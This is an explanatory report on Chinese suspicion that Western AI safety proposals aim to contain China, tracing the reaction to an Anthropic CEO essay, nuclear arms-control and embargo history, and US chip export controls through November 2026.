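# Chinese suspicion that Western AI safety talk serves to contain China

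## What the suspicion claims and who voices it

Many Chinese officials, journalists and scholars think that Western governments and companies use AI safety, at least in part, to hold back China's development. They point to American limits on chip sales, to summits whose agendas Western governments wrote, and to American executives who want the technology to slow down while the United States is ahead. A *containment reading* is any interpretation of a Western safety argument, rule or meeting as at least partly meant to hold China back. The dispute matters because the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models, and an agreement to reduce the dangers would achieve little without both.

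On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called in an essay for slower AI development and tighter limits on chip sales to China. The next day, Huanqiu Shibao, the Chinese-language edition of the state-run tabloid Global Times, stated the suspicion bluntly in a short commentary, which also ran as Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) (roughly, "Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the central charge in English: the essay's true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development". The accusation concerns Amodei's motives, and one can make it while taking the risks seriously, as the commentator did in granting that fast progress in AI has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, which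 the commentary called a problem for all of humanity.

### Three claims

Chinese commentators make at least three different claims, and they often slide from one to another within a single article.

- The *pretext claim*: the stated safety concern is a cover, and the aim is to weaken China.
- The *selective-use claim*: the concern is real, but Western governments and companies apply it where it costs China and spares the United States.
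- The *lock-in claim*: whatever anyone intends, limits adopted now would freeze a ranking in which the United States leads.

An invented case shows how much these differ. Suppose Washington proposes a limit on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. Under the proposal, nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of *compute* (processing power, chiefly from advanced chips) until outside inspectors have tested it. The stated worry is that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

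The pretext claim would be more plausible if Beijing accepted the inspectors and Washington promptly found a new reason to refuse, or if memos showed that officials chose the limit first and came up with the weapons justification later. It would be less plausible if American companies shelved a profitable model because it failed the inspection, since a government that only wanted to hurt China would be unlikely to let that happen.

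The selective-use claim depends on whether Chinese and American labs face the same inspections. Equal enforcement would count against it. But if Chinese labs need outside certification while American labs certify themselves, the claim is right, even if everyone in Washington sincerely fears biological weapons.

The lock-in claim rests on arithmetic and requires no evidence about motives. Suppose American labs have trained models with 100 units of compute and Chinese labs with 30. A slowdown by itself tends to help whoever is behind, because a cap of 100 on everyone stops the American labs while the Chinese labs catch up. But if Washington also denies Chinese labs the chips they need to get past 30, the gap stays the same for as long as the cap lasts.

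In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quoted Xin Qiang, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, as saying that Americans fear China would catch up faster if they slowed down. Xin also said that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. A slowdown could lock in the American lead only if something else held China back in the meantime. In Amodei's plan, chip restrictions would do that. Chen, citing Reuters, noted that Amodei would have democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows.

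Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, comes close to the selective-use claim. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reported his complaint that Amodei accepts the eventual need to cooperate with China while asking for restrictions on its chips, computing power and models. Xiang also called the proposal groundless and hostile, which is nearer to the pretext claim. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. She suspects the company of protecting its market, and someone could share that suspicion and still trust an offer from the American government.

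The right Chinese response depends on which claim is true. If every Western safety proposal is a pretext, no redrafting will help, so China should refuse, or attend talks only to keep its seat. The other two claims allow that a proposal may be sincere, which leaves room to negotiate. Under the selective-use claim, China could make a counter-offer that requires the same inspectors for both countries. Under the lock-in claim, it could bargain over the threshold, the timing and access to chips.

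Chinese officials' behaviour doesn't fit very well with the claim that all Western AI safety talk is a pretext. Two weeks after the Huanqiu commentary, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to keep talking with the U.S. (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, Beijing Review, 2026). This is weak evidence, though, because governments often talk to people they believe are lying.

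### Terms and dates

*Export controls* are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology to foreign buyers or require a license for it. The controls discussed here mostly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. An *AI safety institute* is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States founded theirs in 2023.

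Diplomats call talks between officials *Track 1*, talks between outside experts *Track 2*, and talks that mix the two *Track 1.5*. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western computer scientists have signed joint statements, are Track 2. The US-China AI dialogue of 2026 is Track 1. Its first session took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to the commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's term for AI, and China's State Council calls it an AI dialogue. By November the plans included shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described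 them in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*). A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may therefore be concerned about models that escape human control, hackers, or politically sensitive content.

- October 2022: Washington restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.
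- October 2023: Xi Jinping presents China's Global AI Governance Initiative.
- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva.
- July 2024: Communist Party leaders call for a system to oversee AI safety.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes his predecessor's executive order on AI.
- May 2026: a Beijing summit agrees on new AI safety talks (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).
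- September 2026: the new dialogue opens, and the two governments agree on an incident channel.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, amid new American chip curbs (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)).

### Who speaks, and with what weight

The Global Times, which foreign newspapers often cite when reporting the suspicion, is a poor guide to policy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) passes on a better rule from Alice L. Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, who judges a statement's authority by the rank of the office that issued it. Speeches by top leaders and statements by ministries rank highest.

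Xi and the foreign ministry use milder language. In Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation on safety. Asked about Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. In the remarks that the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he did not allege a hidden motive.

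The commerce ministry was sharper, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. The Associated Press reports a similar complaint, about an American "monopoly", but places it in the ministry's response to American security agencies, which had accused Chinese labs of copying abilities from American models through *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another). In both accounts, the ministry accused the United States of wanting to dominate but did not call its safety concerns fake.

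Editorials in People's Daily also rank high, since they represent the party's Central Committee. Commentaries under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China", rank lower. Michael Swaine, the scholar who published Miller's ranking, first treated these commentaries as nearly official but later placed them at the upper end of the unofficial material. The website an article appears on does not reliably show its rank. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) is a Global Times report on the People's Daily site, so it should be weighed as a Global Times report, even though its location makes it look like the party's verdict on Amodei.

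Miller regards nothing in the Global Times as authoritative, because it is a commercial paper and doesn't speak for its parent, People's Daily. But propaganda officials use it to send deliberately vague signals, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”*. Its former editor Hu Xijin has said that it prints what party officials think in private, as doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *global times* records, though an editor has good reason to want readers to believe that.

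In The China Project's guide, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss suggested using such papers more carefully, as evidence of what public pressure the government will allow and roughly where the limits of permitted debate lie. On that reading, the containment argument was acceptable well before Amodei wrote. *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026), an English-language Global Times editorial from July, blamed a "technological Cold War mentality" for the American chip controls.

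The Chinese and English editions have grown closer over the years, but they still write for different readers. In its 13 September commentary, Huanqiu accused Amodei of wanting to *qia bozi* ("seize by the throat") China, a stock phrase for cutting off key technology. Chen's English article a day later quoted academics, listed safety risks that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed, and described cooperation in a subheading as "the only path forward". One pair of articles proves little, but a foreigner who had read only Chen's would have come away with a gentler picture than a Huanqiu reader in Beijing.

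University and think-tank scholars such as Xin and Xiao speak for themselves, but they reached foreign readers in these stories because Global Times reporters chose them. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robotics and other embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, gave the newspaper a less conspiratorial argument than most. He said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If he is right, Chinese officials will find it hard to treat any essay by such a company's chief executive as private opinion.

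Scholars and scientists can matter more than their formal rank implies. Sheehan found that academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, whereas company executives dominate the American debate. Several of the most senior scientists take the risks seriously. Gao Wen, who has led the Politburo in a study session on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper warning of catastrophe from machines that improve themselves. Andrew Yao, probably the country's most respected computer scientist, joined Western colleagues in 2023 in warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Someone convinced that safety talk is a pretext for containing China would be unlikely to sign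 a Western proposal to slow down.

Huang's case comes from Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which covers three scientists chosen because they are outspoken about safety, so they can't be taken as representative of the profession. It also cautions that prominent Chinese experts avoid contradicting the party in public. But they have room to speak where the leadership hasn't settled on a position, and most of the remarks in question were made in Chinese for audiences in China, so they were unlikely to be a show for foreigners.

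Technology media and personal WeChat accounts have no official standing and can be far angrier than the ministries. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) discusses a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI widely, and he compared Anthropic's control of it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The technology sites Huxiu and 36Kr covered him sympathetically, as did the state-owned business outlet Yicai.

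Liu mostly objects to a few companies hoarding the technology, and only partly to containment of China. His audience on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the social app Xiaohongshu went further. Users overwhelmingly backed him, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism. Zhang concluded that the Chinese technologists who know their American counterparts best are starting to see only anti-Chinese ideology behind American behaviour. People who comment on a viral post are a skewed sample, and censors affect which comments remain. Liu cut short his own remarks about communism because he worried they wouldn't get past the censors, but the post, including its Hitler comparison, was still online five days later.

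## Arms control and technology embargoes in Chinese memory

The suspicion predates current AI models by about sixty years. On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. China was then building its first bomb. Its government denounced the treaty six days later, and did so again in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of its first nuclear test. The statement called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It accused the three powers of protecting their nuclear monopoly, which is the pretext claim. It added that the Americans had since carried out several dozen underground tests, which is closer to the selective-use claim.

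### Three nuclear treaties

In 1963, Beijing proposed, as a counter-offer, that every country destroy its nuclear weapons, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. The first steps included ending all nuclear tests, even underground ones. They also included dismantling all military bases abroad, which Washington would never have accepted.

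Declassified American records support much of the Chinese accusation. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) quotes William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, as recalling that President Kennedy would take political risks to force China to comply with the treaty and mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear plants. Officials started contingency planning for air attacks, looked into a commando raid from Taiwan and asked the Soviet Union to help, but Moscow refused. By October 1964 President Johnson was facing an election and had tacitly decided to accept a Chinese bomb, though his advisers kept looking for trade controls that might slow the programme.

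Fear of nuclear war was also a motive for the treaty. The two superpowers had come close to war over Cuba in 1962, and both felt the danger, as the Chinese nuclear strategist Wu Riqiang wrote in 2021 (Wu, in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*). Wang (2020), a University of Chicago thesis, puts more weight on China and treats the American pursuit of the ban as an attempt to use the Sino-Soviet quarrel to stifle the Chinese programme. Both motives could be real. The treaty failed to hold China back, because China never signed it and tested its bomb fifteen months later.

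The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 fits the complaint less well, because any ranking it locked in put China near the top. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967, including China, keep their nuclear weapons and forbade the other members to acquire any. China still refused to sign, because it thought the two tiers discriminated against developing countries, as Gallagher (2019) explains in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*. Wu objects instead that neither this treaty nor the 1963 one put any real limit on the superpowers' own arsenals, and he is right about that.

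China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Its nuclear industry wanted American technology, and Washington had made membership a condition for full nuclear cooperation. Gallagher thinks this would not have been enough if the superpowers hadn't changed their own policies first. They had agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles and make large cuts in long-range ones, and the United States had taken its nuclear artillery and bombs out of South Korea. Chinese leaders had also begun to worry about an Indian bomb. China seems to have lost little by joining. It kept its weapons and gained standing as a responsible power, though it had to be more careful about whom it sold reactors to.

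The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, is the best evidence for the lock-in claim. Gallagher counts 1,030 American and 46 Chinese tests by then, while *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) gives 1,050 and 45. A country with a long record of tests can alter a warhead and be fairly confident that it will still work, so the ban constrained China more than the United States. Wu concludes that the treaty locked China's weapons programme "at a low technical level". Specialists from the Chinese weapons laboratory and army complained at the time that they would struggle to develop warheads small enough to fit several on one missile.

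China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty anyway, which surprised some scholars. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston had predicted that China would cooperate enough to look good but avoid any commitment that really limited it. Instead, in the last year of talks, China dropped its demand that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It also gave up an exemption for "peaceful" explosions and agreed to let countries cite their own satellite intelligence when requesting an inspection, though very few had any. Gallagher argues that Chinese leaders thought the superpowers were coming round to their view of nuclear weapons, and that China already had an arsenal good enough to deter an attack.

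They were soon disappointed. Congress ruled out joint work on keeping old warheads reliable, and India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998. In May 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's Kosovo campaign, and later that year the Senate voted against the test ban. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. This mattered to China because it had few missiles, and even a modest defence might stop those that survived an American attack. Gallagher thinks China learned from this that Congress or a new president can undo what an earlier president agreed. Donald Trump's pledge in 2025 to match rivals' nuclear tests, reported in Bloomberg's *China Warns of Nuclear Conflict Risks After Trump Orders Testing* (2025), fits that lesson.

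China probably lost something in warhead design, but the test ban limited its arsenal less than the ban's critics feared. Wu puts the Chinese stockpile at about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025, and his earlier article lists the DF-5B, a missile that can carry several warheads. The DF-5B is very large, so it doesn't prove that China built the small warheads its laboratory wanted. China has also kept its promise not to test, and says it will ratify the treaty when the United States does. The Senate's vote against the treaty gave China's leaders a good excuse to leave if they had come to regard it as simply a trap.

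### Embargoes

The embargoes covered ordinary industrial goods as well as weapons, which makes them a closer precedent for the dispute over chips. In 1949 the United States and its West European allies set up CoCom (the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls) to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. Its lists covered arms, nuclear equipment and many industrial products. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War, the allies added a China committee, CHINCOM, in 1952, and banned more exports to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and other allies followed, but the United States kept a near-total trade embargo until 1971. CoCom relaxed its rules for China in the 1980s, when Washington wanted China as a counterweight to Moscow, and closed in 1994.

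After the army killed pro-democracy protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the United States suspended arms sales to China and military contacts. Congress extended the suspension to exports of satellites and police equipment and to nuclear cooperation, though presidents could grant waivers. The European Community imposed an arms embargo that is still in force. China turned to Russia, which began delivering modern fighter jets in 1992.

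The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its members, now about forty, agree on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, but each government decides for itself what to license. The arrangement names no target, and China isn't a member.

Congress tightened the law again in the late 1990s, fearing that American experts who had helped investigate failed launches of Chinese rockets had given advice that would improve Chinese missiles. A 1998 law restricted export licensing so much that American companies could in effect no longer launch satellites on cheap Chinese rockets, and another soon barred Chinese military personnel from a long list of American laboratories and operations. Conservative critics of cooperation, at least, did want to contain China. Gallagher reports that they assumed China would always depend on foreigners for new military technology, and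 hoped that cutting contact would keep the United States permanently ahead.

The Wolf Amendment of 2011 bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special clearance. Its supporters cited technology theft and human rights. China, which had no part in the International Space Station, built its own station, where crews have lived since 2021. Chinese space officials still call the amendment the main obstacle to working with the United States.

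Embargoes do not always fail, but people remember the projects that succeeded despite them, such as the bomb and the space station. Yet China depended on Russian engines for its fighter jets for decades. Not all the cut-offs came from the West. Moscow, then an ally, withdrew its help with the bomb in 1959, before delivering the sample weapon it had promised.

The governments that imposed these embargoes mostly gave hostile reasons for them: a war, a massacre, spying. The record gives Chinese readers good reason to expect that Washington will deny them technology, but much less reason to suspect that it will invent a safety concern to do so. The 1963 treaty is a better precedent for that suspicion than CoCom.

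### Arms control as a trap

Many Chinese strategists have applied the lesson of 1963 to every American proposal since. In *Hardening Chinese Realpolitik in the 21st Century* (2021), a study in the Journal of Contemporary China, Hiim and Trøan traced Chinese assessments of nuclear arms control over the previous decade. Their sources include the 2013 edition of the authoritative military text *The Science of Military Strategy*, the army newspaper PLA Daily, and statements by officials and analysts. They summarised the study for the website War on the Rocks in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (2021).

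Researchers have found that many Chinese strategists see American calls for arms control as a trap, meant to lock in American superiority, weaken China's deterrent and win the moral high ground. The 2013 text describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Chinese observers dismissed President Obama's vision of a world without nuclear weapons as "hollow talk", and pointed out that he was modernising the American arsenal. They grew more sceptical under Trump. When his administration asked China to join American-Russian talks, many analysts thought it wanted someone to blame for the collapse of New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Their views remained largely unchanged when Biden took office.

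In 2020, while trying to bring China into arms control talks, Trump's envoy Marshall Billingslea made the suspicion more plausible by saying that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". Hiim and Trøan consider the Chinese view too cynical but not baseless. China then had a little over 200 warheads and the United States about 3,800, and American officials had offered few specific ideas that would suit Beijing. Quotations from prominent texts can't show what share of strategists think this way, and people who write for an army have some reason to dwell on threats.

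People who hold this suspicion can still want to negotiate. In 2021, Wu told his Chinese readers how Henry Kissinger prepared for the first missile talks with Moscow. Kissinger wanted a moderate deal, but he suggested offering a more ambitious one first, to placate supporters of disarmament at home. He attached a demand for on-site inspections because he knew the Soviets would refuse it. This is a clear example of a safety proposal made in bad faith, but Wu concluded from the same history that China should publish the rough number of its warheads, prepare its own negotiating plans and shed its "fear and resistance" towards arms control.

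### Thin leads and wide leads

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in May 2026 that some Chinese observers have drawn a general rule from this history. They think Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails to constrain others when the American lead in a technology is thin, and relies on pressure and restrictions when the lead is wide. The article's author, who has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, doesn't say who these observers are or test the rule against cases, but the episodes above allow a rough test.

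| Episode | American lead over China | What Washington did | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo of the 1950s | Very wide | Blocked trade | Yes |
| 1963 test ban | Total, since China had no bomb | Sought a treaty and considered force | Partly |
| Export rules of the 1980s | Wide | Relaxed them | No |
| 1996 test ban | Over 1,000 tests to about 45 | Negotiated a treaty | No |
| Satellite and contact bans, 1998–2000 | Wide | Cut off cooperation | Yes |
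| Exit from the missile defence treaty, 2002 | Wide | Dropped a guardrail | Yes |
| Call for three-way nuclear talks, 2019–20 | Wide but expected to shrink | Asked for talks and threatened an arms race | Partly |
| AI talks of 2026 | Months | Opened talks and kept chip controls | Partly |

That is a weak pattern, and different cases would give a different result. In the two cases that don't fit it, political relations explain Washington's decisions better than the size of its lead does. In the 1980s it relaxed its controls because it had a common enemy with China, even though the technological gap was still enormous. In the 1990s it negotiated a test ban from a position of great strength.

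The rule fits the American-Soviet record better. Wu divides that history into an arms race without limits until 1972, three decades of treaties, and a decline after 2002, when the two powers were no longer evenly matched. Even a perfect fit wouldn't show bad faith. A country far ahead in a dangerous technology can reduce the danger by refusing to sell it. Once a rival can build the technology itself, refusing no longer works and the leading country has to ask for restraint. A government sincerely afraid of AI would therefore behave much as the Chinese observers describe.

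Chinese policy may follow a similar rule from the other side. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, describes a weaker power that keeps its forces secret and puts building them up ahead of reassuring others. He expects it to take risk reduction more seriously once it trusts its arsenal to survive an attack. Rust (2025), in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, is hopeful that China's build-up may be creating an opportunity for talks. Gallagher's history counts against this, since China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed the test ban when it was very far behind. In her account, progress came when Beijing thought that others were moving towards its ideas. If Gallagher is right, waiting for China to catch up is a poor plan for AI, and it would matter more whether Washington accepted limits on itself first.

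### From warheads to models

The Chinese government now discusses AI and arms control together. In January 2022 Fu Cong, then its senior arms control diplomat, proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers widen their talks to include missile defence, space and "even AI", as The Japan Times (2022) reported. So Beijing was willing to discuss AI in talks among nuclear powers when it could help set the agenda.

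In November 2025 the Chinese government published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, its first white paper on the subject in twenty years. The government complains that a few countries restrict developing countries' peaceful use of technology "in the name of nonproliferation". In the section on military AI, it opposes stretching the idea of national security and calls for an end to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". The memory of past technology embargoes has thus become part of China's official position on AI. Throughout the paper, the government blames "a certain country", meaning the United States. The Jamestown Foundation found no such direct blame in the 1995 and 2005 white papers.

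The same document also says that China has signed or ratified more than twenty arms control treaties and keeps in contact with the Wassenaar Arrangement. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member. China evidently accepts foreign inspectors under rules that apply to everyone, but it is much more guarded about its nuclear forces. Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* notes that the white paper avoids commitments on transparency, and an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) finds Beijing more interested in evening up deterrence with the United States than in arms control.

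The fear of inspection is the part of this history that Chinese experts apply most directly to AI. In the test-ban talks, China wanted strict conditions for on-site visits because it thought powerful countries might use them to spy. Geopolitechs reports the same worry about joint testing of AI models, and describes the problem as worse than with nuclear weapons because a thorough check may require access to a model's training data, code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so an inspector could in principle take a working copy. Testing a model only from outside avoids this risk but proves less. The article also repeats the lesson of 1999, that Congress or the next president may abandon whatever an American administration signs.

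The nuclear analogy is poor in other respects. Governments ran the nuclear tests and had no customers for them. Companies build most frontier AI for sale, and the same model may have both medical and criminal uses, so limiting it costs ordinary businesses money, which limits on warheads never did. This strengthens the Chinese objection, because an AI safety rule can do the economic damage of an embargo.

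AI also spreads more easily. China couldn't gain the experience of a thousand American nuclear tests by reading about them, but an AI lab can learn from published research, hire a rival's engineers or download a model whose weights are public. A gap of months is therefore much harder to freeze than the gap of 1996, at least without limits on chips. Verification is harder too. Seismographs can detect most underground explosions from far away, but no instrument can detect a training run that way, and counting models gives little indication of what they can do.

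In 1963 China had no nuclear weapons and objected to the nuclear powers' efforts to keep it from getting them, but it would be a full party to a two-country AI agreement. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese analysts dislike that prospect because it would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. Beijing gave a similar reason in 1968 for refusing a treaty that let it keep its nuclear weapons.

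## Chip export controls and the safety arguments made for them

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling the best AI chips to China without a licence. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in such technology was no longer enough. "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible," he said. The belief that the chip controls are meant to hold China back therefore mostly matches stated American policy. The controls' connection to AI safety is less clear.

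### How the controls work

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, above the main limit of 4,800.

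At first the rules covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, because training a large model means linking thousands of chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 chip and kept selling it to China as the A800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about links and began to count performance per square millimetre as well, so that nobody could escape the limit by buying more and smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have come under the rules.

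| Nvidia chip | Score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992, with slower links | Unrestricted until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Unrestricted until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

Other rules are meant to keep China from making such chips itself. Companies need a licence to supply tools to Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory, and Americans may not help those factories without one. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits in 2023. The American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, which is why they apply to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors.

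Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. BIS restricted this in November 2026 with a rule that the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that work as one network count as one data centre, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

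### Tightening and reversal

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which would have extended chip licensing worldwide. Close allies would have bought chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and China would have stayed shut out. The rule also controlled the weights of the strongest closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the controls on weights.

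US policy on the H20 reversed twice in 2025. In April, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China after all, because some might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. By July the administration had decided to allow the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the change to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip". In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

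After a summit with Xi in 2025 and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump went further and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

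This time Chinese authorities held up the sales by withholding approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s piled up in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China.

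BIS released its rule on remote access in the same week, shortly after the scandal that led Huang to resign (CBS News headline, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They were warm to each other in public but left the chip dispute unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

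More restrictions may follow. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said at the end of November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reported his remarks and a Republican congressman's prediction that both parties would back new legislation. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Goujon and Reynolds say Washington could use the controls to bargain or enforce them strictly, but they think a middle path is more likely.

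### Washington's stated reasons

When BIS announced the first controls in 2022, it said that China used advanced chips to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. In 2023 it said more about military uses of AI, such as electronic warfare, and about facial recognition. Officials came closest to an AI safety argument with the diffusion rule, when they warned that advanced models could help non-experts design weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks. Even then, they were mainly concerned about who would use the models. In justifying the controls, officials have said little about the possibility of people losing control of an AI system, which worries many safety researchers.

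The reasons for the November 2026 rule were narrower still. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The bureau's mission statement, printed below the announcement, includes promoting "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". According to the announcement, the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury wrote the rule. Bessent has also been the one describing the plans for AI safety talks with China, so Chinese negotiators are unlikely to treat the two policies as separate.

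Morrison Foerster, a US law firm that advises companies on the export controls, describes them as part of a "larger geopolitical effort". It says they aim to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, for civilian as well as military purposes. There is a reasonable case for covering civilian uses, because the same data centre can serve both a bank and a weapons laboratory, and outsiders cannot tell which it is serving. But this also means that the controls hold back ordinary Chinese businesses.

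All this fits the pretext claim badly, because Sullivan stated his aim openly. The lock-in claim fits much better, since he wanted the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible."

### What Beijing objects to

China's commerce ministry responded to the remote-access rule on 17 November. The Chinese text, in 每日经济新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), uses the stock phrase *fanhua guojia anquan gainian*, roughly "overstretching the concept of national security". Officials who use this phrase accept that the concept has a proper use, but complain that Washington has extended it to normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries. This complaint is closer to the selective-use claim than to the pretext claim, although the ministry was objecting to a security argument rather than a safety one.

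The ministry also said that the rule went against what Trump and Xi had agreed. It asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if it refused, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun was harsher, accusing the United States on the same day of "economic coercion" and of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither ministry mentioned AI safety in these statements, and BIS hadn't mentioned it either.

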